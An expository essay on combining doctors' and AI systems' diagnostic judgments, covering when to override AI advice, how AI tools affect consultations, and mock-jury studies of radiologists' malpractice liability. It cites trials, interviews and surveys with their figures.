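The more the doctor's and the AI's errors overlap, the stronger the case for deferring to the AI when they disagree, because the doctor would avoid fewer of its mistakes. Overlap also makes agreement less reassuring. An answer they agree on is right 97% of the time if their errors are independent, but 93% of the time if they share six errors per 100 cases.

The formula can be checked against real decisions from Chanda's experiment, in which the doctors and CORA had the same written questions and no doctor had examined a patient. In 219 of the 736 decisions, only one of the two was right at first. The doctor was right in 48 of these (22%), compared with the 26% that the formula gives for their accuracies. The share was lower because the doctor and CORA were both wrong more often than they would have been if their errors were independent (44 times instead of about 27).

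Doctors and LLMs still make different mistakes often enough that combining their judgments is worthwhile. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) found in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* that combining the separate diagnoses of people and AI models gave the best results. In Chanda's experiment, someone who always knew whether to believe the doctor or CORA would have been right 94% of the time.

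A system's stated confidence might help a doctor decide whether to defer to it. In *AI-supported clinical decision-making*, Hofmann (2026) simulated doctors whose trust depended on the AI's confidence, and most of them made better decisions. But Hofmann programmed the AI to be much more confident when it was right. A real system that is confident when it is wrong would mislead the doctors who most need to be warned of the error.

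### The argument for AI alone

If doctors ignore much of the advice from a system that outperforms them, a hospital might do better without their review. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and his coauthors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla make this case in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026. They argue that LLMs already rival or outperform physicians at taking histories, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who step in to correct it will probably make its results worse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

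Two of the four have a financial interest in that future. Medical Economics notes that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and that Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai, OpenAI and other AI companies. These interests are a reason to check their evidence closely, but some of it is strong. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex published cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In one small area of real care, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

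Other comparisons overstate the AI's advantage. When Microsoft's diagnostic system beat physicians about four to one on 56 difficult cases, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also cites loss of skill among endoscopists as a reason to expect the gap to widen, but the evidence for that loss is mixed.

Vaccaro's averages and most rows of the table reasonably support the step from "AI is better alone" to "doctors make it worse." However, the doctors in those results had little practice with the system and no rule for when to override it. Agarwal's analysis suggests that doctors and AI could do better together than they have so far. The essay's argument is strongest for tasks where the doctor has no information that the AI lacks and the AI has a long record of being right. It is much weaker when the doctor is examining a patient in person.

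John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, took the opposing view in Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that physicians have to be in the loop. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want an LLM to treat them in an emergency room. Many people would not, but their reluctance doesn't show which kind of care is safer, and there are better arguments for leaving the decision to a human.

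Benchmark cases differ from real patients because someone has usually already chosen the relevant facts and written them down clearly, which is part of the diagnostic work. Ranji, a physician, adds in his reply to the essay (*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*) that better performance on a measured task does not necessarily improve patients' health. In a randomized trial at Kenyan primary care clinics, an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. That trial tested clinicians using AI, though, so it does not favor the doctor-and-AI team over AI alone. Evidence on patients is scarce for every arrangement. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, and only four of the 26 on treatment decisions measured clinical outcomes in real care.

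Cost comparisons can differ between benchmarks and clinics. Microsoft's system spent 19.1% less than the physicians did to diagnose its cases. But *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) cites research in which LLMs recommended more tests and referrals than treating physicians did. It also cites a study in real outpatient care where clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. Doctors have to decide which tests are worth the patient's time and money, a constraint an LLM doesn't face when it lists every possible test.

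Another argument is that treatment choices depend on values. The override formula works only if there is a right answer, and there may be none when a patient with angina is choosing between tablets and a procedure. One patient may accept a higher risk now to relieve symptoms, while another may want to avoid hospital. This is a good reason for the patient to have the final say. It supports involving a doctor only to the extent that doctors are better than an AI at finding out what patients want, which the diagnostic trials did not test.

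The third argument, that someone must catch the AI's rare failures, is weaker when the doctor is much less accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI is wrong in five cases out of 1,000, and a doctor who is right 80% of the time reviews them all. If their errors are independent, the doctor will disagree with the AI 203 times and be right in four of them. Overriding the AI every time would correct four mistakes and create 199. To protect patients from a very accurate system's mistakes, a doctor needs a more specific reason for concern than a different opinion, such as a wrong patient's record, a missing test result or a recommendation that would be dangerous if mistaken.

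### Appropriate reliance on a better system

Chanda and colleagues define appropriate reliance as accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Their doctors did both moderately well, accepting CORA's correct advice 64% of the time when their own answer was wrong and keeping their own correct answer 65% of the time when CORA was wrong. A doctor who always copied CORA would have scored 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second, the pattern the researchers associate with automation bias. But that doctor would have been right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the doctors in the study.

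A definition that depends on knowing who was right is useful for scoring an experiment, but a doctor can't apply it during a consultation. When a system is usually better than its user, a more practical definition is following the system by default and overriding it only for a reason that outweighs its better record. Missing information can be such a reason, as it was with the chest examination. A known weakness in the system may be another, but only if doctors do better in the same cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI that was good overall performed poorly in complex cases, but physicians working without it chose an optimal treatment in only 47.1% of their decisions on such cases.

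Checking the system's sources can also give doctors a reason to accept or reject its answer. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the doctors who rated its sources thought at least one supported the answer, and on 65.8% otherwise. When CORA was wrong, doctors who had the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only eight of 23 if they thought a source supported it. The researchers didn't control how convincing the sources looked, and doctors already leaning toward CORA's answer may have judged its sources generously. Still, checking can evidently fail when a source seems to support a wrong answer.

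Finally, a doctor can accept that the AI is probably right and still not act on its answer. Agarwal's radiologists acted as if a false alarm were half as bad as a missed abnormality, which makes follow-up worthwhile whenever the chance of an abnormality is above one in three. For possible angina, the threshold should be much lower. If missing it would do 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary referral, referral is worthwhile when the chance of angina is above about 5%. With the accuracies used here, the doctor in the opening consultation had a 31% chance of being right, or 10% if angina is uncommon among such patients. Either figure is high enough to justify referring the patient to the cardiologist.

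## The third wheel effect: delay and lost meaning in the consultation

Most experiments on AI advice leave out the patient. In a clinic, a doctor has to decide with someone who may be frightened, may want a different treatment and may ask what the computer is for. *A “Third Wheel” Effect in Health Decision Making Involving Artificial Entities* (Triberti, Durosini and Pravettoni, 2020) predicts that an AI adviser will sometimes delay decisions, distort what patients say and leave people unsure who is in charge.

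They focused on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. Under the older paternalistic model, the doctor decided alone, and the patient might not understand the decision or follow it. To share a decision, the patient has to learn about the diagnosis, the treatments and their risks, and the doctor has to learn what the patient wants, doubts and fears. An AI that proposes diagnoses and treatments adds another opinion, which somebody has to fit into this exchange.

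A third wheel is a person who tags along with a couple and isn't needed. The extra person usually feels out of place, and the couple may feel awkward too. Researchers had already used the phrase for fathers who felt excluded from parenting and for social media that strained relationships. The comparison doesn't quite fit medical AI, because software that catches a heart condition the doctor missed is useful.

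### The predictions

In *Deep Medicine* (2019), the cardiologist Eric Topol hoped that AI would take over technical and administrative work and give doctors more time to listen. Triberti and colleagues replied that it would also give doctors a new job, as mediators between the AI and the patient. The doctor would have to review each recommendation, approve or refine it, explain it and answer the patient's questions. Even patients who received an AI's advice directly at home would want a doctor's approval before changing a drug or dose.

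This extra work is one source of what they call decision paralysis. In one of their two examples, a tumour board, the group of specialists who plan a cancer patient's care, has to settle a diagnosis when only half its members agree with the AI. In the other, an AI advises a patient to stop a medicine because a wearable device has registered side effects, but the patient struggles to reach the doctor for confirmation. They also expect delay when a recommendation is hard to understand or explain. This is a separate problem, since a clearer explanation would not help a patient who can't reach the doctor by phone.

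"Confusion of the tongues" comes from the psychoanalyst Sándor Ferenczi, who used it to describe how adults and children misread each other because they experience relationships so differently. Triberti's group applies it to a patient with a general malaise or vague discomfort that is hard to describe. Because the AI requires information in particular formats and categories, the doctor may choose the nearest category and lose the rest, as the doctor in the opening consultation did by recording a brother's last illness as "family history: yes". The group also expected that patients who sense the doctor isn't really listening may stop mentioning their doubts and feelings, and may later ignore the treatment plan.

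The last prediction is role ambiguity, or confusion about who has authority. If the doctor and the AI describe the illness differently, the patient may not know which opinion to follow, or may suspect that something else is doing the doctor's work. The doctor may also find the AI's orderly medical account easier to follow than the patient's, and so give the patient's less weight. This overlaps with confusion of the tongues, so a researcher could count it under either heading. The paper's most striking example is a news story about a patient and family who were shocked to receive a terminal diagnosis from a doctor on the screen of a moving robot. Because the doctor was human, the story is more about breaking terrible news by video than about AI advice.

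| Predicted problem | Part of care affected | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision paralysis | Organization | Plan how teams will handle the AI's output and fit it into existing procedures |
| Confusion of the tongues | Communication | Train doctors in how patients may see the AI, and double-check information that has passed through it |
| Role ambiguity | Relationships | Teach patients what the AI does in their care |

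The psychologists called their account "speculative in nature" and reported no data. They reasoned from research on other technologies and on how doctors and patients communicate, and they recommended observing real consultations once AI was in use. They gave no baseline for judging the effects. A tumour board can disagree without an AI, and doctors have always simplified what patients tell them. Showing a third wheel effect therefore requires evidence of more delay, or more lost meaning, than occurs without AI.

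### Earlier computers in the consulting room

Researchers were studying computers in the consultation long before computers could give much advice. *Has general practitioner computing made a difference to patient care?* (Sullivan and Mitchell, 1995) reviewed 30 reports from the previous decade on desktop computers in primary care. The same year, *How do desk-top computers affect the doctor-patient interaction* (Greatbatch, Heath and colleagues, 1995) compared videos of family doctors' consultations from before and after their practice installed a computer system.

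*A study of general practitioners' perspectives on electronic medical records systems* summarizes what the videos showed. Doctors gave minimal replies while they typed, delayed answers until they had finished a task, and changed the subject abruptly to collect information the system required. Patients often timed their remarks to avoid interrupting the doctor's computer work. This happened even though the system gave no advice about the diagnosis.

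*Beyond the 'dyad'* (Swinglehurst, Roberts and colleagues, 2014) describes an annual asthma check in which an on-screen template directed the conversation. British practices received incentive payments for these checks. The template included smoking, although the patient's record already showed that he had never smoked. The nurse read this out while looking at the screen, and the patient didn't respond until she turned to face him. As she typed in the answer, she said "excellent, that's great" towards the computer. Swinglehurst and colleagues interpret this as satisfaction at meeting a requirement, with the patient as an onlooker. They chose their cases for being revealing, so the example shows how a template can take over a conversation but not how often it does.

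Patients seem to mind the computer less than these recordings might suggest. Several studies found that they regarded it as normal and were no less satisfied. In *Instant availability of patient records, but diminished availability of patient information*, researchers interviewed 24 patients straight after their appointments, and none felt that the screen was an obstacle. But satisfaction is a weak test of lost meaning, because patients may not notice what they didn't get to say. *Shifts in doctor-patient communication between 1986 and 2002* compared videos of Dutch consultations about high blood pressure. Patients in the later videos talked less (109 utterances on average, down from 139) and expressed fewer worries, although the visits were no shorter. Much else changed in medicine over those 16 years, so we can't attribute the decline to computers, but a satisfaction survey could miss this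 kind of loss.

The computer can also bring doctor and patient together. *Does sharing the electronic health record in the consultation enhance patient involvement?* cites research suggesting that looking at the screen together may help patients take part, though one study found this in only 8% of family doctors' consultations.

Pearce and Sandoval (2020), in *Consulting with a computer*, expected computers to start "interacting (or intruding)" in the consultation in new ways. A record-keeping system affects the conversation mainly through the doctor's typing and the entries it requires. A system that gives advice also produces an opinion about the patient, which may conflict with the doctor's and which the patient may want explained. It also makes poor entries more harmful. An entry such as "family history: yes" gives little detail, but in an ordinary record another doctor can ask about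 it later, whereas in a risk calculator it immediately helps determine whether the patient appears to need a referral.

### Time and disagreement

Computerized decision aids, which calculate a patient's risks and set out the options, came after the record-keeping system and before today's AI. In *Medical communication and technology*, Kaner, Heaven and colleagues (2007) filmed 29 consultations in which older patients with atrial fibrillation discussed taking warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, to reduce their risk of stroke. One doctor used paper guidelines. A second used a short computer program that showed the patient's own risks and benefits, and a third used a longer program that also calculated how the patient valued different states of health.

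The median consultation lasted 21 minutes with the paper guidelines, 31 with the short program and 44 with the long one. Doctors did not get faster with practice. The closing phase took longer with the computers, and the videos showed doctors often printing summaries or explaining the computer's role. They were spending time as mediators, as Triberti and colleagues would predict 13 years later.

However, explaining the computer can account for only part of the extra time. Each version had its own doctor, so one talkative doctor could have lengthened a whole group of consultations. The doctor with the guidelines was meant to give advice, while the other two were meant to share the decision with the patient, which takes longer even without a computer. The long program also included a standard gamble, in which patients choose between a certain state of health and a gamble on a better or worse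 one. This typically took 35% of the consultation, or about 15 minutes, which is more than the 13-minute difference between the two programs, so most of that difference was time spent asking patients what they valued.

Newer software can save time, at least when the doctor works alone. In the ALLIANCE trial, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues gave 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three rheumatology cases from published reports. Half could use Prof. Valmed, an LLM tool with European certification for medical use, and half used their ordinary resources. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that physicians with the software averaged 94 seconds per case, while the others averaged 206.

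They were no more accurate, with a correct leading diagnosis in 33.3% of cases against 35.0% in the control group. Before consulting anything, the two groups had been right in 22.2% and 23.3% of cases, according to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026). The software therefore helped about as much as ordinary searching did, in less than half the time. Physicians using the software more often had the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions (49.2% against 39.2%), but this difference could have been due to chance.

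The trial counts against the idea that doctors generally hesitate over an AI's advice. If anything, these physicians decided too readily. Those with the software rated their confidence at 39% before using it and 57% afterwards, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy grew from about 17 percentage points to 24. Physicians in the control group were also overconfident. Exploratory analyses suggested substantial over-reliance on the software, and its users may have saved some of their time by checking less than the control group did. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* reports that five radiologists who tried four commercial AI tools also became faster and more confident without becoming more accurate.

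In ALLIANCE, however, nobody had to explain anything to a patient. The software saved just under two minutes per case, so a two-minute conversation about its suggestion would cancel the saving. Consultations in the Madrid simulation, where doctors spoke to virtual patients, were about 11% longer with the AI assistant.

The extra time is sometimes worthwhile. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, from the same German research group as ALLIANCE, students with an LLM averaged 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for those without one, but they were also right more than twice as often. A longer consultation is a sign of decision paralysis only if the added time improves neither the decision nor the patient's understanding of it.

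None of these trials recreated a split tumour board or a patient waiting for approval. The nearest evidence on disagreement comes from *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* (Burns, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 18 English GPs. They were taking part in a trial of software that calculates the risk of six cancers from the patient's record and interrupts the consultation if any of them reaches 2%. National guidance recommends urgent referral at 3%, and the designers chose the lower threshold to give doctors a chance to ask about further symptoms. The tools use established risk scores and are much simpler than an LLM but, like an adviser, they introduce a possible diagnosis that nobody in the room has asked for.

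These GPs said they set aside alerts they disagreed with, for example if they had already investigated the symptoms behind the alert or had a more plausible explanation for them. They also expected to pay less attention to alerts over time. A GP who dismisses an alert this way isn't paralyzed by it, but the patient may be worse off if the alert was right.

Some disagreements with an AI system ought to slow a doctor down. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (Di Palma, De Benedictis et al., 2026) treats a conflict between clinician and system as a diagnostic signal. It recommends examining the inputs and looking for missing information, then seeking a second opinion if the stakes justify it. If a tumour board orders another biopsy because half its members reject the AI's recommendation, the patient waits longer but may get the right treatment.

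The evidence supports a modest version of the prediction, that AI advice can lengthen a consultation when the doctor has to discuss it with a patient. It contradicts the general claim that AI slows doctors down. Studies have not tested whether AI causes decision paralysis, where a decision stalls because people can't agree on or explain what the AI recommends. A hospital could test this by introducing the AI on some tumour boards and not others, then comparing how often each board postpones a decision and how long patients wait for treatment.

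### Three heads in the consultation

One of the GPs described using the cancer tools as "having almost three heads on suddenly": one for what the computer might be telling them, one for the patient and one for their own thoughts. This is very close to the third wheel idea, and the GP was describing consultations with real patients.

Meaning is also lost because the software can only use symptoms that somebody has entered as codes, and the GPs interviewed did this inconsistently. One said of diarrhoea, "There's no way on God's earth we are coding that regularly." Another called the coded information "completely unreliable". The GPs thought they mostly coded symptoms they already considered important, so the alerts tended to concern patients they were already investigating. Patients with vague, uncoded symptoms might trigger no alert, although they could benefit most from a second opinion.

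That supports the first step in the prediction, since part of the patient's account never reaches the software. The next step is that the doctor pays less attention to whatever doesn't fit, and the interviews contain evidence for and against this. GPs who dismissed an alert because the patient's story offered a better explanation gave the story more weight than the software. But one GP complained that the tool was another thing taking doctors "away from why the patient has actually come to see you". Most believed that the patient's agenda should come first, and feared that the alerts could displace it.

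Interviews with doctors can't establish whether they listen less when they use these tools, because a doctor who has stopped listening may not realize it. Burns and colleagues did not interview patients or record any consultations. They invited 70 GPs and interviewed 18, who had only recently started using the tools and may have been unusually interested in cancer diagnosis.

Meaning can also get lost between the software and the patient. The GPs disagreed about whether to tell patients the percentage on the screen. One felt obliged to share it because "it's their risk", while another thought it was for the doctor alone. More GPs thought percentages weren't suitable for patients, who might misunderstand them or become anxious. At the 3% referral threshold, 97 patients in 100 do not have cancer, so the same number can reassure one person and alarm another. Many GPs preferred to talk about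 the symptoms and risk factors behind the score. That may well be clearer, but patients who don't know that a score prompted their referral can't question the score.

### Free text and AI note-taking

The tools in the GP interviews depend on codes, but a patient can tell an LLM "I haven't felt right for weeks" without anyone having to categorize the remark. Triberti and colleagues anticipated systems that understand ordinary language, but still expected them to fail with vague complaints because such systems lack a doctor's emotional intelligence. Their argument about data fields is now outdated. The rest is harder to dismiss, since a transcript may not convey a patient's frightened expression, and a summary can omit a remark that the transcript contains.

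AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, are therefore the best place to look for confusion of the tongues today. In a randomized trial of 238 outpatient physicians that Di Palma and colleagues describe, one scribe reduced the time physicians spent on notes, but another produced no statistically significant reduction. The trial also reported occasional inaccuracies serious enough to matter clinically. These errors show the drafts need checking, but not whether the scribes tended to drop the patient's worries while keeping the medical facts.

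To find out where information gets lost, a researcher could ask patients before the visit what they most want the doctor to know, then trace each item through the recording, the AI's draft and the signed note. An item missing from the recording would be something the patient never said, and one in the recording but missing from the draft would be the scribe's omission. The study would also need notes that doctors wrote themselves for comparison, because busy doctors leave things out too. Patients might also say less if they know software is recording them, a concern that Di Palma's group found in its sources.

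Reviews of AI in shared decision-making contain little evidence of this kind. In *AI and shared decision-making*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and colleagues (2026) started with 927 articles and kept 78 according to the review's main text, or 66 according to its abstract. Thirty were conceptual papers, 20 were observational studies, mostly of physicians' and patients' attitudes, and only six were experiments. They identify poor communication and neglect of patients' preferences as leading risks, but with so few experiments, the literature mainly shows that many writers expect these problems. Di Palma's group analysed 21 sources and found that most looked at accuracy, usability, workload or opinions, while only a minority directly measured the quality of the shared decision.

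They do draw attention to a kind of lost meaning that the 2020 paper did not discuss. In a review of 67 studies on AI and patients' values, many of the systems inferred patients' preferences from data, and few helped patients work out their own priorities. Suppose software predicts, from the choices of similar people, that the woman with chest tightness would rather take tablets than have a procedure. The prediction may be correct for most women like her, but if the doctor treats it as her answer, nobody learns that she would accept almost any procedure to avoid her brother's fate. Most of these systems were still theoretical or at the proof-of-concept stage, so this too is a warning rather than an observed harm.

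### Attention for the patient

Topol's hope that AI would free doctors to listen has some indirect support. An AI scribe that shortens note-writing gives the doctor time, but Di Palma and colleagues point out that the relationship with the patient benefits only if the doctor spends that time on listening, explaining, checking or follow-up. A clinic could instead use it to book another patient.

A fixed questionnaire can leave more time for conversation. In *Barriers and facilitators to using a web-based tool for diagnosis and monitoring*, Danish GPs described having patients with depression complete a standard questionnaire online. One GP, who was worried about the growing number of forms in medicine, preferred the web version to paper because it freed time in the consultation, and the GPs welcomed the extra time for dialogue. The questionnaire isn't AI, and the evidence is again the doctors'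 own opinion. But it shows why fixed categories need not stop patients from talking, since these GPs nearly always read the answers and then used them to start a conversation with the patient.

Recordings of consultations also give some reassurance. Kaner and colleagues classified what doctors and patients said in the ten minutes before each decision. Only 7% of the doctors' talk was social or emotional, compared with 15% of the patients', and neither share differed significantly between consultations using paper guidelines and those using computer programs. But the study covered only 29 consultations and could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Learning to use electronic health records* found that trainee family doctors used the computer less when the conversation turned to lifestyle or psychosocial matters. The doctors may have turned away from the screen to listen, or patients may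 have waited for them to look up before raising anything personal.

*The Artificial Third* (Haber, Levkovich and colleagues, 2024) goes further and argues that an AI could strengthen the relationship between therapist and patient. Psychoanalysts have long held that a "third" element both threatens a pair and makes its work possible. In one of the paper's imagined sessions, an AI speaks as the patient's inner voice, and the patient talks back to it with the therapist's help. This is as speculative as the 2020 paper, but it exposes the assumption behind "third wheel" that a third party can only get in the way.

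The evidence therefore partly supports Confusion of the tongues. Doctors who use coded risk tools report that the codes miss much of what patients tell them, and the asthma recording shows a template steering a conversation away from the patient. The prediction that patients will notice, hold back and abandon their treatment has not been tested for AI advice. Kaner's recordings are weak evidence against the idea that computers crowd out emotional talk.

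The GP interviews provide some support for role ambiguity. One GP, torn between the patient's priorities, the alert and their own judgment, asked "where does the responsibility lie?" The question is most pressing when a GP decides not to act on an alert and the patient turns out to have cancer.

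## Who decides and who is blamed

A doctor who uses an AI to make a decision usually bears the blame alone if the decision is wrong. Traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, as *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* points out, although an opaque system makes it harder to prove what caused an error. Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer.

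When it is unclear who is in charge, keeping the AI's opinion on file puts pressure on the doctor's judgment. Some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the patient's images. If a doctor dismisses a finding and the patient comes to harm, the patient's lawyer can show the finding to a jury.

Radiologists faced a version of this problem before AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and struggle to excuse a trained specialist for missing it. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious once it is known. A stored AI finding makes the miss even harder to defend, because it shows that the software flagged the abnormality before the harm occurred.

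### The mock-jury experiments

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University tested how such a finding affects jurors, in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They recruited 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes them as "everyday people", not radiologists. Of these jurors, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and 682 read about one who had missed a lung cancer in a patient who then died.

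The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions of the case, described in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* One version had no AI. In two, the AI also missed the abnormality, and in the other two it found it. Some participants also learned the AI's error rate. When the AI had missed the abnormality, this was its false omission rate (1% of its all-clear results were wrong). When it had found the abnormality, this was its false discovery rate (50% of its alarms were false). Participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the plaintiff.

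| Version of the case | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Support for the plaintiff was higher when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when there was no AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed (p = 0.01) and 13.5 points for the lung cancer. When the AI had also missed the bleed, support was slightly lower than with no AI, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.33).

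In the brain bleed case, support for the plaintiff fell by 24 points when participants learned that half the AI's alarms were false, and by 16 points when they learned that only 1% of its all-clears were wrong. The corresponding drops in the cancer case were about six and seven points. With roughly 136 people reading each version, drops that small could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that disclosing error rates helps a radiologist comes mainly from the brain bleed case.

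Bernstein attributes this to people thinking of AI as "magic" and becoming more sympathetic to radiologists when they learn that it makes mistakes. This fits the 50% figure well but the 1% figure less well, since an AI whose all-clears are right 99 times in 100 sounds very reliable. Participants may have reasoned that if such a good system missed a bleed, it must have been hard to see. If so, evidence that the AI is accurate would help a radiologist who agreed with it and hurt one who overruled it. Error rates may become a weaker defense as systems improve, but the researchers did not test an AI whose alarms were nearly always right.

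### Reading the scan twice

In a March 2026 follow-up in *Nature Health*, Bernstein's group asked whether the radiologist's way of working also affected the verdict. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes 282 participants who read a version of the brain bleed case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

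Half the participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, with the AI's result already available. The others read that the radiologist had examined it first without the AI and then again with its result. In the single-read version, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the double-read version (p = 0.0002). AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the double-read figure is close to the result with no AI at all. That comparison is less rigorous because the no-AI result comes from an earlier experiment with different participants.

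The radiologist who did two readings had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so participants may have given credit for the extra care, the independent opinion, or both. The researchers could separate these explanations with a third version in which the radiologist looks twice but sees the AI's result both times. A hospital would want to know, because a second reading takes time and an independent first opinion might be enough. The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the experiment shows that reading twice can make a radiologist look more careful, but not that it prevents mistakes.

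### When jurors judge a treatment

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment, run in March 2020, that asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 American adults to judge a choice of treatment. The experiment tested legal scholars' warning that doctors who followed an AI's unorthodox advice would be more exposed to lawsuits, which could discourage them from using AI.

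Each participant read about a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose five times as large. The doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave.

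| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard | 5.09 | 3.87 |

The AI's support raised the rating by 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor chose, and choosing the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points whatever the AI had recommended. Both affected the rating, as Tobia and colleagues had predicted, but the AI's support made nearly twice as much difference. A doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice received a better rating than one who gave the standard dose against it.

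These results suggest that the scholars' warning was wrong, or at least too simple. But every version of the experiment included an AI, so it can't show whether following the AI's advice protected doctors or rejecting it exposed them. Bernstein's experiment included a comparison without AI, and there the change came mainly from disagreement. The two experiments also concern different decisions, and jurors may forgive a debatable dose more readily than a missed tumor.

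The researchers excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who finished the survey because they failed comprehension checks, but the results were much the same when everyone was included. They predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common.

### Pressure to defer and to order tests

Baird argues that these attitudes give radiologists strong reasons not to disagree with AI. He says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that "if you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". A radiologist who thinks an alarm is false can avoid that risk by ordering another scan. The patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort of more tests, and everyone pays for them. Bernstein also worries about this kind of defensive medicine, according to Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI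 could face legal jeopardy* (2026).

An invented example shows roughly how large this incentive is. Suppose a radiologist examines 100 flagged scans and believes each has a 2% chance of showing a real bleed. If the radiologist dismisses all 100 flags, two patients will come to harm. If both sue and their cases reach a jury, the radiologist can expect to lose 1.5 cases at the rate in Bernstein's experiment, compared with 1.1 without AI. Further tests would avoid nearly all of these losses. Defensive testing was therefore already attractive without AI, and the AI's flag increases the expected losses it avoids by about 30%.

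Deferring to the AI wouldn't always protect the radiologist from blame, however. Half the participants in the brain bleed case, and nearly two-thirds in the cancer case, sided with the plaintiff even when the AI had made the same mistake. Bernstein's group tested only missed abnormalities. Jurors might also blame a radiologist who believed a false alarm and left a stroke patient without a drug that would have helped, but the study didn't include such a case.

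Tobia and colleagues add that the risk of a lawsuit depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed, as well as on how jurors would judge the doctor. A doctor with good reason to think the AI is wrong can prevent the harm by rejecting its advice. Stremitzer makes the same point in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, but advises doctors who are merely in doubt to accept the recommendation.

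None of these experiments observed doctors, so they are evidence of an incentive but not of a change in medical practice. Doctors may also respond by avoiding the software. The American Medical Association says worries about liability make doctors hesitant to adopt AI.

The experiments also differed from a real trial because participants read a short account and answered alone, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. In a real case, one expert might explain how often the AI raises false alarms, while another might say its warning was impossible to miss. The patient would also have to prove that the mistake caused the injury. Most malpractice suits against radiologists never reach trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* But lawyers settle cases partly by predicting what a jury would do, so jurors' attitudes can affect settlements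 too.

Courts have set few precedents on liability so far. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer avoided liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

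The shortage of precedents may not last. In Berlin's records from Cook County, Illinois, the first lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced, the first over CT came after eight years, and the first over MRI came after four.

### The proposed liability shield

In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. It also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If a hospital, insurer or other organization requires physicians to use a particular AI, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for harmful errors.

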